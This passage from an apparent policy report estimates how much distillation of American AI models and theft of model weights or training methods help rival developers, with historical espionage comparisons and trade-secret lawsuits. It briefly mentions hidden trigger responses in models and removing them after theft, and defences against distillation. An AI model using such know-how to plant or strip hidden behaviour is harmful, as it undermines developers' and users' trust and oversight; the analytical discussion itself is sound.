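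Those replies show that text from American models was in the training data. Lambert says they come from training on a teacher's output, since the student picks up phrases that are common in it. But a model could also pick up a few such phrases from the many chatbot conversations posted online, so the replies can't show how much the text improved the model.

Some of the researchers work for the military. One People's Liberation Army unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that describe what computer code does, and reported almost no loss of quality. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, had an older OpenAI model answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by hand. They said this greatly improved their own model.

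Most of these projects built small tools for narrow jobs, trained on the answers of models that were already well behind the frontier when the papers appeared. They are evidence that Chinese military researchers can make cheap specialised models, but they do little to explain how Moonshot or DeepSeek got so close to the leaders. Cheung warns that publication takes one to two years, so current work is probably more advanced.

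Cheung's review also has errors. The note for a paper on removing hidden markers from copied models leads instead to one on classifying text with limited hardware. Cheung presents another paper as an effort to hide copying, but its title suggests it is about planting hidden behaviour in a model that several parties train together. Cheung concludes that distillation is important in China but "not decisive", although the summary at the top calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models.

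A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, found much the same. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and made 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was that a team could ask an expensive question once and reuse a good answer as often as it liked.

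### Does the steady gap point to copying?

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, makes the strongest claim for the effect of distillation. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), he writes that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones since early 2025. He thinks this pattern fits independent research less well than a repeating cycle in which Chinese developers distil a new American model and release their own a few months later. Without distillation, he writes, the American lead "might be far larger than seven months".

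Mahmood adds that China doesn't have the chips or the concentration of talent to keep up on its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives him some support, arguing that the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, have tended to come from the companies with the most compute.

But a steady gap is weak evidence of distillation. The gap would also stay fairly constant if both developers improved at the same speed, or if the follower used the leader's published research, hired its former staff or worked out its methods from its products. In the ChinaTalk estimate, Chinese developers would be about seven months further behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely. Distillation is only one way of following, so on that estimate it accounts for less than seven months.

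CNAS argues that skilled and well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. It probably is worthwhile, but it is so cheap that this would be true even if it saved very little time. Even at the $50 per million output tokens that Exame reports for Anthropic's Fable model, 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range for the February campaigns, would cost $20 million. The companies also cut their costs by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

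CNAS also cites Chinese researchers, including Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS takes "shortcuts" to mean distillation. It adds that few Chinese firms sell expert-written training data, so Chinese developers may be getting it from American models instead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that Chinese suppliers would probably fill that need once there is demand. It describes an end to distillation as a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, since the large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

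Toner told the Senate that distillation probably gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. Lambert went further in February, saying that it was not a crucial factor in their later-stage training and that its effect was hard to measure in months. He also argued that a developer that distils a model need not stay behind it forever. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, he thinks largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

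The American and Chinese governments disagree about distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's Commerce Ministry called distillation "a common practice" that American companies use too, and accused the United States of double standards.

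The Fudan scholars make the same complaint. They point out that Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained well-known models on the output of OpenAI's models, and that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor example is weaker than they suggest, because Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5 for others to build on, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Distillation could save a developer several months whether or not it is normal or legitimate.

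### The comparison that would settle it

Measuring the effect properly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and keeping everything else the same. The difference in ability could then be converted into months of progress. On CAISI's scale, for example, American models gained about 460 points in eight months, or roughly 58 points a month. If leaving out the distilled data lowered a model's score by 100 points, distillation would have saved its developer a little under two months.

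CNAS explains why nobody has publicly measured this gain. An outsider would need the Chinese developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are spread across several American companies. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, and Epoch AI expects the cost of frontier training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. The Chinese developers have what they need to measure the gain, but they have no reason to publish the result.

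Researchers can test the effect of distillation on smaller models, and Epoch AI has found that it clearly improved some publicly available models on specific benchmarks. But the effect could be quite different in a very large model that goes through much more reinforcement learning afterwards.

Comparing finished models reveals little about how much developers gained from distillation. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if science and programming skills are easier to copy, but so would a decision by Chinese developers to focus their limited compute on the skills customers pay for.

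Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, support tough action against distillation but concede that the size of its effect is "unclear and disputed". They worry that Americans will overestimate China's independent ability, as they overestimated the number of Soviet missiles during the Cold War. The opposite mistake would be to assume that Chinese developers will stall as soon as they lose access to American models' answers.

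### What happens when answers and chips become scarce

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. This provides a rough test of how much copying has helped Chinese developers. If they had relied heavily on it, their progress should slow noticeably over the following months.

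There are signs that developers have gained from distillation, or copying a rival's model through its answers. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). Another source said the defences had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. This is fairly good evidence that distillation helps, because it undercuts Moonshot's public position on K3.

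But the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on November 19, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Z.AI had still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and the source expected the rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. By this account, the release was already delayed by one or two months before the rule, only partly because of distillation, and the rule could add at least as much again.

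Compute seems to matter more to Moonshot than distillation does. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to a person familiar with its operations, Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, because capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. The same person thought K4 might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. Nobody has reported that defences against distillation caused a delay that long.

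This is an internal forecast for the worst case, which may not happen. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs. People close to the company may also prefer to blame a chip shortage because it is less embarrassing than admitting that the company lacks answers from American models.

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that cutting off American models' answers has an effect sooner than cutting off overseas compute (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). He said this is because the answers matter for the later training behind interim releases, while overseas compute is used in the large pretraining runs behind new flagships.

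Distillation and access to advanced chips also depend on each other. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, because an American company's chips generate the examples. Anthropic says a developer needs advanced chips to distil at scale. A developer that lost both would probably be delayed by more than the sum of the delays from losing each alone.

DeepSeek may be the clearest test over the next year. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while DeepSeek and Z.AI have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. If DeepSeek also falls behind, the loss of answers from American models is a more likely cause than the rule on overseas chips. If it keeps pace while Moonshot slips, compute is the better explanation. The test isn't clean, because Huawei's chips might also cause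 delays.

Distillation has probably saved one to three months for the Chinese developers that rely on it most. Z.AI's delay suggests the lower figure. The upper figure comes from Tom's Hardware's forecast that the gap will grow from as much as six months to about nine, because of the chip rules as well as the defences against distillation. This estimate is a guess based on a few anonymous accounts and one forecast, and it could be too low if the defences take longer to have their full effect. But it is well below the seven months that a Chinese developer might gain by stealing a leading model's weights.

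### What the United States has done about it

In April 2026 the White House science office said it would help companies defend themselves and look for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish them. The September advisory gave mainly practical advice. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), it recommended that companies verify customers' identities and watch for accounts that run around the clock in patterns unlike a person's. It also suggested giving suspected distillers altered answers, or quietly moving them to a weaker model.

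*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls for stronger penalties. It recommends that the government consider putting the developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them, and assess sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen trade secrets. IAPS admits that treating a model's answers as a trade secret would be a new reading of the law. When American officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. In September, China's Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as an excuse to suppress Chinese companies.

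Toner warned that some defences would catch legitimate customers, and that focusing on distillation could distract from break-ins and spies. Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell access to their best models, and that restricting chip sales would do more.

If the defences do work, they will also make the weights more tempting to steal, because a developer with a stolen copy could distil it without limit.

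## What did earlier industrial espionage gain for states?

Records of a few earlier technology thefts between states are good enough to estimate what the thief gained. These cases are a useful check on estimates for AI, which rest on growth rates and assumptions because no one has yet seen the full effects of stealing a frontier model. The best records come from East Germany.

### Twenty years of East German spying

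During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and East Germany got around the restrictions partly by spying. The Stasi, its secret police and intelligence service, recruited engineers and other employees of Western companies as informants. State companies could send the Stasi requests for material. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered related material in 1988, and the Stasi recorded the request as a partial success.

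The Stasi logged the scientific and technical reports it received from the West in a database, which survived the fall of the regime by luck. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the database to estimate how much the spying had raised East German productivity. They explained their method at length in a 2017 working paper, whose figures differ from the published ones.

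The database holds 189,725 reports, each with a date, the informant's code name and a few keywords. Glitz and Meyersson matched the 2,000 most common keywords, such as "microelectronics" and "metallurgy", to 16 industrial sectors wherever they could. About two-thirds of the reports they could match to a sector concerned computers, office machines and electronics.

They also needed each sector's productivity in both countries. They used total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Nobody can observe it directly, so they calculated its growth as

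Δ ln A = Δ ln y − 0.33 × Δ ln k

where A is productivity, y is output per worker and k is capital (machinery, buildings and so on) per worker. If output per worker grew by 9 percent and capital per worker by 12 percent, productivity grew by about 5 percent.

The main test was whether a sector's gap with West Germany narrowed more after the Stasi had received many reports about that sector. They estimated

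G(t+3) − G(t) = ρS + ηP − θG(t) + sector effect + year effect

G(t) is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity in year t. S is the number of reports received over the previous three years per million euros of East German output. P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications, also relative to output, and stands in for each country's own research. The sector effect controls for lasting differences between sectors, and the year effect for anything that affected all sectors at once.

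The working paper estimated ρ at −0.049, which means that a sector with 1.4 more reports per million euros (one standard deviation) closed about 6.9 percentage points more of the productivity gap between East and West Germany over the next three years. The published figure is 7.3 points, according to *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022) by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank.

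### Was the spying the cause?

The Stasi chose its targets, so the link could reflect those choices rather than any effect of the spying. The spying would look more useful than it was if the Stasi aimed at industries that were about to catch up anyway, and less useful if it aimed at industries that were about to fall behind. Rapid innovation in West Germany would also hide some of the benefit, because it would widen the gap at the same time as it gave informants more to steal.

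Glitz and Meyersson tried to get around this with two sources of variation that the Stasi's later plans did not determine. First, they predicted the flow of reports using only informants who were already active in 1970, and held constant the sectors those informants reported on. This gave a somewhat larger effect, −0.066. Second, they looked at productive informants who stopped reporting, most of whom had probably retired or lost their jobs. This gave −0.121, but it could overstate the effect if West German counterintelligence caught more spies in the industries that were advancing fastest. Neither result differed from the original estimate by more than chance could explain, so they kept the original, which was the smallest of the three.

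They also ran the test on 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's reports. If the reports only tracked something about West German industry, those countries should also have appeared to gain on West Germany, but taken together they did not. East German spying raised East Germany's productivity growth but had no detectable effect on West Germany's.

This is good evidence that the spying helped, though there were only 16 sectors and the estimates of its size are less secure.

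### How much East Germany gained

According to the published paper, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. Earlier versions gave smaller estimates. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* summarises one, and ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2020) gives another figure from a 2017 version.

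The table puts these figures on one scale. In the 2017 working paper, East German productivity grew by an average of 4.6 percent every three years, or about 1.5 percent a year. The last column shows how long growth at that rate would have taken to produce the same gain.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of having no spying, as stated | Loss in productivity relative to West Germany | Equivalent years of growth |
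|---|---|---|---|
| Glitz and Meyersson, June 2017 | gap 6.3 percentage points larger | about 6 percent | 4 |
| Barcelona School of Economics | gap 9.5 percent larger | about 9 percent | 6 |
| ITIF, 2020 | productivity 10.3 percent lower | 10.3 percent | 7 |
| Glitz and Meyersson, 2020 | ratio 13.3 percent lower | 13.3 percent | 9 |

The published figure deserves the most weight, but the spread of estimates suggests that the result depends heavily on how the economists set up the calculation. The figures in years are also rough, because the growth rate already includes whatever the spying added.

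Four to nine years is a large gain, but East Germany needed two decades and nearly 3,000 informants to get it. Even then, its industry was only about a third as productive as West Germany's in 1989. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, the gap widened. By the working paper's figures, West German electronics was 376 percent more productive than East German electronics in 1972 and 416 percent more productive in 1989. Without the spying, the 1989 figure would have been 562 percent, so the wider gap doesn't show that the spying failed.

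It was also cheap. ITIF reports a return of more than 500 to one on a programme costing about €11 million. The cost figures come from the intelligence service's last head, and Glitz and Meyersson advise caution about them, but the return would still be more than 50 to one if the true cost were ten times larger.

### Which secrets mattered

Most of the reports seem to have been worth little. From 1980 the Stasi graded many of them for quality and rated only 2.8 percent of those "very valuable". In the working paper, each "very valuable" report had roughly 80 times the effect of the average report, while reports that the Stasi graded as average had no detectable effect. But reports in the lowest grades also seemed to help, so the grades may not have reliably measured what factories could use.

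The spying also helped most in industries where East Germany's productivity was already close to West Germany's. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the productivity gap. The effect of a report was about 12 times as large in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the largest, where it could have been zero. They think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received. By contrast, studies of ordinary research spending have tended to find larger returns in industries that are further behind.

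Spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research. Sectors that received one standard deviation more reports later filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros of output, a difference of roughly half the East German average. This result is statistically weaker than the main one, and patents are an imperfect measure of research, particularly in a planned economy.

In the working paper's simulation, East Germany would have patented more without spies, which would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost by not spying. Glitz and Meyersson discuss the work of the historian Kristie Macrakis, who judged the programme a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs. They agree that the country's own research suffered, but find that the stolen information was worth more than the research it displaced.

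### The Soviet atomic bomb

Stealing the design of the American atomic bomb saved the Soviet Union less time than is often assumed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb team, worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 and spied for the Soviet Union. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), he described the implosion method, in which conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates, and passed on a sketch of the bomb with important dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed that design. Its chief designer, Yulii Khariton, later told the historian David Holloway that he and the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly.

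Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the Soviet atomic bomb programme, the Carnegie Corporation reports. The Federation of American Scientists says the atomic spies together saved about two years, "according to some estimates". The crash programme ran from August 1945 to August 1949, so a saving of two years would mean that espionage shortened it by about a third, from six years to four.

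American forecasts are a poor measure of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. In October 1946 American intelligence analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to a CIA history. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says that in 1946 a group of scientists forecast a bomb in about 1951, and quotes the physicist Arthur Compton saying two years later that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. These dates were too late, partly because the forecasters did not know how much the spies had delivered, but perhaps also because they underrated Soviet physicists. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated, in an unpublished paper, that a bomb might need only about ten kilograms of uranium. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that Soviet scientists could have built the bomb without the intelligence,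 though more slowly.

The Soviet Union couldn't use a bomb design until it had the fissile material to build it. In August 1945 its leaders didn't know where they would find enough uranium. Khariton had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany that year, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That is half the time that all the spies saved, by the FAS estimate. Kurchatov expected a bomb in 1947, but problems with plutonium production shut the first production reactor for a year. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, many of them in uranium mining. The stolen design could have saved time only if Soviet physicists would otherwise still have been working on their own design when the plutonium was ready.

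Some of the stolen material lay unused. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report showing that an atomic bomb was possible. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb project, didn't see the report until about a year later. He then had to hide the source from most of his colleagues, some of whom credited his knowledge to remarkable scientific intuition.

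Stolen ideas could also be wrong. Fuchs had told the Soviet Union about the early American design for a hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and is far more powerful than an atomic bomb. By 1950 American physicists had found that the design would not work, and in spring 1951 they found one that would. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), Soviet scientists kept working on their version of the failed design until early 1954, when they found the working idea themselves. The theft did prompt the Soviet Union to start work on the hydrogen bomb, and the dead end did not stop the whole programme because Soviet scientists also had a design of their own, which they tested in 1953.

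### Copying IBM's computers

In the mid-1960s Soviet planners decided to base a new family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360. The Soviet Union had many computer models that could not share programs, and copying a proven design promised to save time and much of the cost of writing software. The Soviet Union and East Germany secretly obtained IBM machines to work from.

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) reports that production of the RYAD computers began about three years late, in 1972, and that the Soviet Union and its allies had built about 1,700 by the end of 1975, 10 to 15 percent of what they had planned. The computers had about a quarter of the intended memory. Users often couldn't run IBM's programs without changing them, and the disc drives broke down frequently.

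East Germany made the best copy, and an American manufacturer that examined it found it highly reliable. East German engineers took an IBM machine apart and measured its components. The CIA estimated that they then needed at least 7,000 person-years to build a production prototype.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that the first and second generations of Ryad computers each arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied. IBM was already selling its next line, the System/370, when the first Ryad machines came out. The decision to copy IBM may have locked in this lag, because a country that copies finished products can't start until the product exists, and it repeats the delay with each generation unless it learns to copy faster.

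But the CIA blamed much of the delay on other things, including rigid planning, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and extreme secrecy that kept Soviet engineers from learning about each other's work. The Soviet Union was already well behind when it decided to copy IBM, and nobody knows whether its own designs would have done better. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, called the machines backward by Western standards but still of considerable economic importance. The evidence shows that copying did not close the gap, but it can't show whether copying widened it.

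Even a complete foreign factory did not guarantee success. The Soviet Union bought one from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory. The Japanese handed over the plant in December 1976, the year they stopped making such memory themselves. In its first 18 months the plant made fewer than eight million bits, less than 5 percent of its rated output, because Soviet metal was of low quality. The purchase was legal and came with full documentation, so a thief with stolen plans would probably have done worse. The CIA still thought detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap "at least temporarily".

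### Weapons that are too complex to copy

American officials have often warned that China could match the United States militarily by stealing its technology. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, worried that cyberespionage could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history", according to a Washington Post article.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder. They reject the common view that a country gains from being behind because it can use the leaders' research for free. They argue that modern weapons have become so complex that producing them now takes a very different industrial system, which a thief cannot easily reproduce. In their view, this complexity has more than offset the help that imitators get from global trade and better communications.

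Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had changed naval warfare. China has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite far better access to foreign information than Germany had. Gilli and Gilli compare the two cases and conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money.

The first part of the argument is more convincing than this conclusion. China's fighters can lag behind America's even if stolen data saved its engineers several years, just as East German electronics fell further behind while spying was helping. To show that imitation saved no time, Gilli and Gilli would need to estimate how long China would have taken without it, which is far harder for a secret aircraft programme than for 16 East German sectors with two decades of records. Their two cases also differ in more than complexity, since Germany in 1900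 was much closer to Britain industrially than China was to the United States when China began modernising its air force.

### Which lessons apply to a stolen model

One of the closest historical parallels to stealing a model is the smuggling of silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire by two monks in the sixth century. The empire used the eggs to build a profitable silk industry, which broke the Chinese monopoly on production. The monks did not have to understand how silkworms make silk, because the silkworms would reproduce as long as somebody fed them mulberry leaves. Stolen model weights are just as easy to multiply, but running them requires chips.

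Most of the difficulties that slowed the Soviet bomb, the Ryad computers and China's fighters came after the theft, when the thief had to manufacture something. A stolen model needs no manufacturing and would probably take weeks to get running, while copying a System/360 took years. Gilli and Gilli's argument is therefore a poor reason to think stolen weights would be worth little, although it applies strongly to stolen chip designs. It also applies to the know-how for building the next model, which the weights do not contain.

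The East German results are a better guide to stolen training methods than to stolen weights, because engineers have to work the methods into their own projects, as East German engineers did with what was stolen for them. Chinese developers are close to the frontier, so they could probably use a large share of the methods they stole. Being close also means they would gain less from stolen weights.

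The finding that a few reports accounted for most of the gain probably applies to both model weights and training secrets. One weights file, or one important training secret, could be worth more than the two thousand pages that Linwei Ding copied at Google. The number of known break-ins is therefore a poor measure of how much thieves have gained.

A stolen model is also easier to trust than a stolen document. Beria could not easily tell whether the British report was genuine, and Soviet physicists needed years to find out that the American hydrogen bomb design would fail. A thief can test a stolen model on difficult problems, although hidden behaviour would be harder to find. Stolen research plans are riskier, because a thief with few chips could waste computing time on ideas that the developer later drops.

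It is harder to judge whether theft would weaken a country's own AI research, as it seems to have done in East Germany. There, the same state stole the technology, ran the factories and decided what researchers worked on. Chinese AI companies compete with each other, and if an intelligence agency kept a stolen model for its own use, Moonshot and DeepSeek would have no reason to do less research. The risk would be greater if the agency gave the model to one favoured company. That company might save money by doing less training of its own, and if the model's owner then closed the breach, the company could end up further behind than if it had never had the model.

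## What would a rival company gain?

A Chinese company that got a stolen model from its government would still have to earn money with it, and the model's owner could examine anything the company sold, whereas an intelligence agency can use a stolen model for years without showing it to anyone.

A court can also make a company hand over its internal messages, stop using what it took and pay damages. The company would have trouble keeping the theft secret. Dozens of engineers might need to work with the stolen files, and one of them could later go to work for the victim, since researchers often move between the leading AI companies.

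The leading American companies are also only a few months apart, which leaves little time for a theft to pay off.

### Selling a stolen model

Banerjee points to the greater computing power and better next release of the company whose model was stolen. That company also has an advantage in a price war. The money it spent on training is gone whether or not it keeps its customers, so it can cut its price to just above the cost of running the model.

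Suppose the owner spends $5 to generate a million tokens, the thief spends $10 because it has older chips and fewer customers, and both charge $15. The owner can cut its price to $8 and still earn $3 per million tokens, but the thief would lose $2 by matching it. The thief saved perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but that doesn't lower its running costs.

These numbers are made up, since companies keep their running costs secret. But renting the 32 older Nvidia chips on which Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 costs $64 an hour. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, a company renting that setup would have to sell about 4.3 million tokens an hour, day and night, to cover the rent. (This ignores what customers pay for the text they send in.)

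The argument holds well for a small company but less well for a leading American one, which could probably run a competitor's model about as cheaply as the owner does. But the leading company already has a model nearly as good. If its own next model were six weeks from release and it needed a month to get the stolen one running, it would gain two weeks at most. Changing the stolen model's style and trying to remove any hidden response to a secret phrase could use up those two weeks.

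A company with plenty of chips but a weak model of its own would gain the most, though it has lawful alternatives. Cloud companies such as Amazon already sell access to Anthropic's models, and anyone can build on an open-weight model. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building on Chinese open-weight models by July 2026.

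### Using stolen material in private

A company could avoid most of these problems by keeping the stolen model off the market and using it to train its own. The new model would probably not learn a hidden response unless the company happened to include the secret phrase in its questions to the stolen model.

Stolen training methods would be easier still to hide, and they could help even a company that isn't behind. Say two companies are exactly level. Each has found ten improvements that raise the efficiency of training by 10 percent, but only six of the ten are the same. If one company steals the other's list, it gets four new improvements, which together multiply its effective compute by

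1.1^4 ≈ 1.46

At the growth rates used earlier, with methods improving threefold and compute growing fivefold a year, that is worth about 1.7 months of progress. Neither company was ahead, so measuring the lead alone would miss this gain. The estimate may be too high, because improvements found separately often overlap and add less when combined.

A rival's notes on failed experiments would also save a company money and time. If the notes let it skip a tenth of its own experiments, it could finish a year's research about five weeks sooner or cut the cost by a tenth.

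A company could also benefit from knowing when a rival will release its next model and at what price, because it could then release its own model sooner or cut prices first. This knowledge goes out of date quickly and doesn't improve anyone's models, so it is probably worth less than the methods.

A leading American company would probably save a month or two by stealing a competitor's methods, and less by stealing its model weights, unless the model was still unreleased.

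### What older thefts earned and cost

Three well-documented cases from other industries show what companies have paid for taking a competitor's technology.

| Company accused | Victim | What was at issue | What the accused company paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker | TSMC | Chip-making processes | $175 million in 2005 and $200 million in 2009, plus shares and warrants for about 10 percent of the company |
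| Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines | American Superconductor (AMSC) | Turbine control software | $57.5 million settlement and a $1.5 million fine, both in 2018 |
| Uber | Waymo, Google's sister company | Self-driving technology | Shares worth about $245 million in 2018 |

The Sinovel case is the closest to model theft, because Sinovel could copy the software and use it at once. In 2011 Sinovel, AMSC's largest customer, got the source code from an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary and stopped buying from AMSC. According to the US Justice Department, Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million at the time and had contracts to buy over $700 million more. In 2018 it paid $59 million, about 7 percent of that $800 million. It still had to get parts from somewhere, so it didn't save the whole amount, but it probably saved far more than it paid.

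AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and cut almost 700 jobs. A theft can cost the victim much more than the thief gains. AMSC discovered the theft when its engineers found the stolen software running in one of Sinovel's turbines. An AI developer might similarly recognise its own model in a competitor's product.

TSMC accused SMIC of hiring more than a hundred of its employees and asking some of them to bring trade secrets with them. After the companies first settled, TSMC sued again in 2006, saying SMIC was still using its technology, and won before a California jury in 2009. SMIC became China's largest chipmaker but never caught up with TSMC, because it had to master production as well as learn TSMC's methods.

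Uber gained the least. In 2016 it bought a start-up founded by Anthony Levandowski, who had helped lead Google's self-driving project and downloaded thousands of its files before leaving. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, sued, and Uber settled without admitting that it had used any of Waymo's secrets. At the end of 2020 Uber gave up on building its own self-driving cars. It handed the unit to another company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

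Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one document, which tracked the Google project's goals and the technical problems it had run into. His theft suggests that records of a project's plans and past problems are worth taking. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it.

Payments on this scale wouldn't reliably deter a company that expected to save a lot. If a theft saved $300 million in research, and the company had an even chance of paying what Uber paid, it would still come out about $180 million ahead on average. But penalties can now be larger. Since 2016, federal courts have been able to triple the damages for a deliberate theft and fine a company up to three times what the secret was worth to it, including the research costs it avoided.

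A ban on using the secret would probably worry an AI company more than the money. California law lets a judge keep such a ban in place long enough to cancel the commercial advantage gained from the theft, so the law also measures a secret's value partly in time. But the Waymo case took a year from the first complaint to the settlement, and the other two took six or seven years from the first accusation or theft to the final payment. An AI company that gained two months from a theft would have used up its advantage long before the trial.

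### The lawsuits against OpenAI

No AI company has won a trade secrets case against a competitor over the training of a frontier model. The most direct attempt was by Elon Musk's xAI, which sued OpenAI in September 2025 and accused it of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets.

Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She refused xAI's request for six months to look for more evidence, and xAI filed a revised complaint in March.

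By then the case had narrowed to a single event, as Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains. xAI said that its engineer Xuechen Li had described the reinforcement learning and other late-stage training behind its Grok 4 model in a presentation to OpenAI while applying for a job there. xAI had to show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing a competitor's secrets, and for this xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential". But the word could have referred to Li's agreement to keep OpenAI's hiring process private.

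Judge Lin also held that a company does not break the law just by listening to a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and she read "acquiring" as something a company has to do actively. A job applicant who volunteers a former employer's secrets can get into legal trouble without making the new employer liable.

The judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI again on June 15, this time without letting xAI revise its complaint. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs the same day, according to *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* (Blumberg). *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (Konnath, 2026) reports that the judge refused OpenAI's request on September 30 because xAI's claims, though too weak to succeed, were not baseless enough to justify making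 it pay.

The ruling doesn't establish whether OpenAI learned anything useful, because the judge found xAI's complaint insufficient before either side had to prove its account at trial. If OpenAI did hear how xAI trained Grok 4, xAI got no remedy from the courts for at least nine months, and by then those methods were old.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns consumer devices, but its allegations are much more specific than xAI's. Apple says that Chang Liu, a former engineer, kept a company laptop and used a security flaw to download dozens of confidential files after he started work at OpenAI. It also says that Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's hardware chief, asked job applicants to bring parts and prototypes to their interviews. If that is true, OpenAI sought the secrets, which xAI could not show.

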